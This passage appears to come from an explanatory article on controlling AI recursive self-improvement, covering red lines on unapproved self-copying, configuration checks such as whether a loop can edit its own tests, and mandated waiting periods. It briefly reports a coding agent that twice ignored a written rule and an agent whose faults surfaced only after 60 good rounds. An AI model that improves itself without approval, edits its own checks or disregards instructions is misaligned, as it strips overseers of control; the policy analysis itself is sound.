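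Such records might be needed because, according to the filing, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the work, to the point where no person or group can easily understand or control them. Logs can restore some of that visibility, but if AI systems read the logs, they again share blind spots with the models they review. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

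### Limits on control instead of pace

Chinese and Western researchers agreed on several proposed red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and assist.

This line depends on whether people approve the improvement, whatever its speed. A system that improved itself by 1 per cent a year without anyone's permission would cross it. A laboratory that doubled its pace would not, as long as a person approved every change. The line therefore addresses the concern about uncontrolled self-improvement much more directly than a threshold for acceleration does.

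The line is also harder to apply. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers approved the experiment and wrote the rule for accepting new versions, but they did not approve each of the 80 agents. Whether the system crossed the line depends on whether "approval" means consent to a process or to every change it makes. Taken literally, the words "be able to" also forbid any system that could improve itself if someone let it, even if nobody does. That would cover many current coding agents, which can rewrite their own scaffolds. The line has no legal force, and a binding version would have to settle both questions.

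*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson's proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration is a useful criterion because an inspector can examine it directly. Access rights and written procedures determine whether a loop can edit its own tests, or whether a person has to release each new version. An inspector could check these in days, without estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

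### Waiting before the next step

Developers can also limit self-improvement by imposing delays. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

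A waiting period improves reliability only if people use it to test a model before its faults can enter a successor. Two weeks is enough to rerun a set of benchmarks, but it is little time to find faults that appear only after long use, like those of the customer service agent that behaved well for 60 rounds. METR's study of a single company took 11 weeks, which is shorter than the wait Amodei proposes for legislation but longer than the one his company has adopted.

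techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to these limits. The company alone knew the original training date, and it decides for itself which research counts as safety work and which as capabilities work. The article compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions its author gives to coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule in capital letters.

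An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could resolve the objection about dates fairly easily by checking when a training run began and which model the research teams were using on a given day. The exemption is harder to police because research into why a model makes mistakes can serve safety and capability equally well, and a better automated code reviewer would make the next model both safer and quicker to build.
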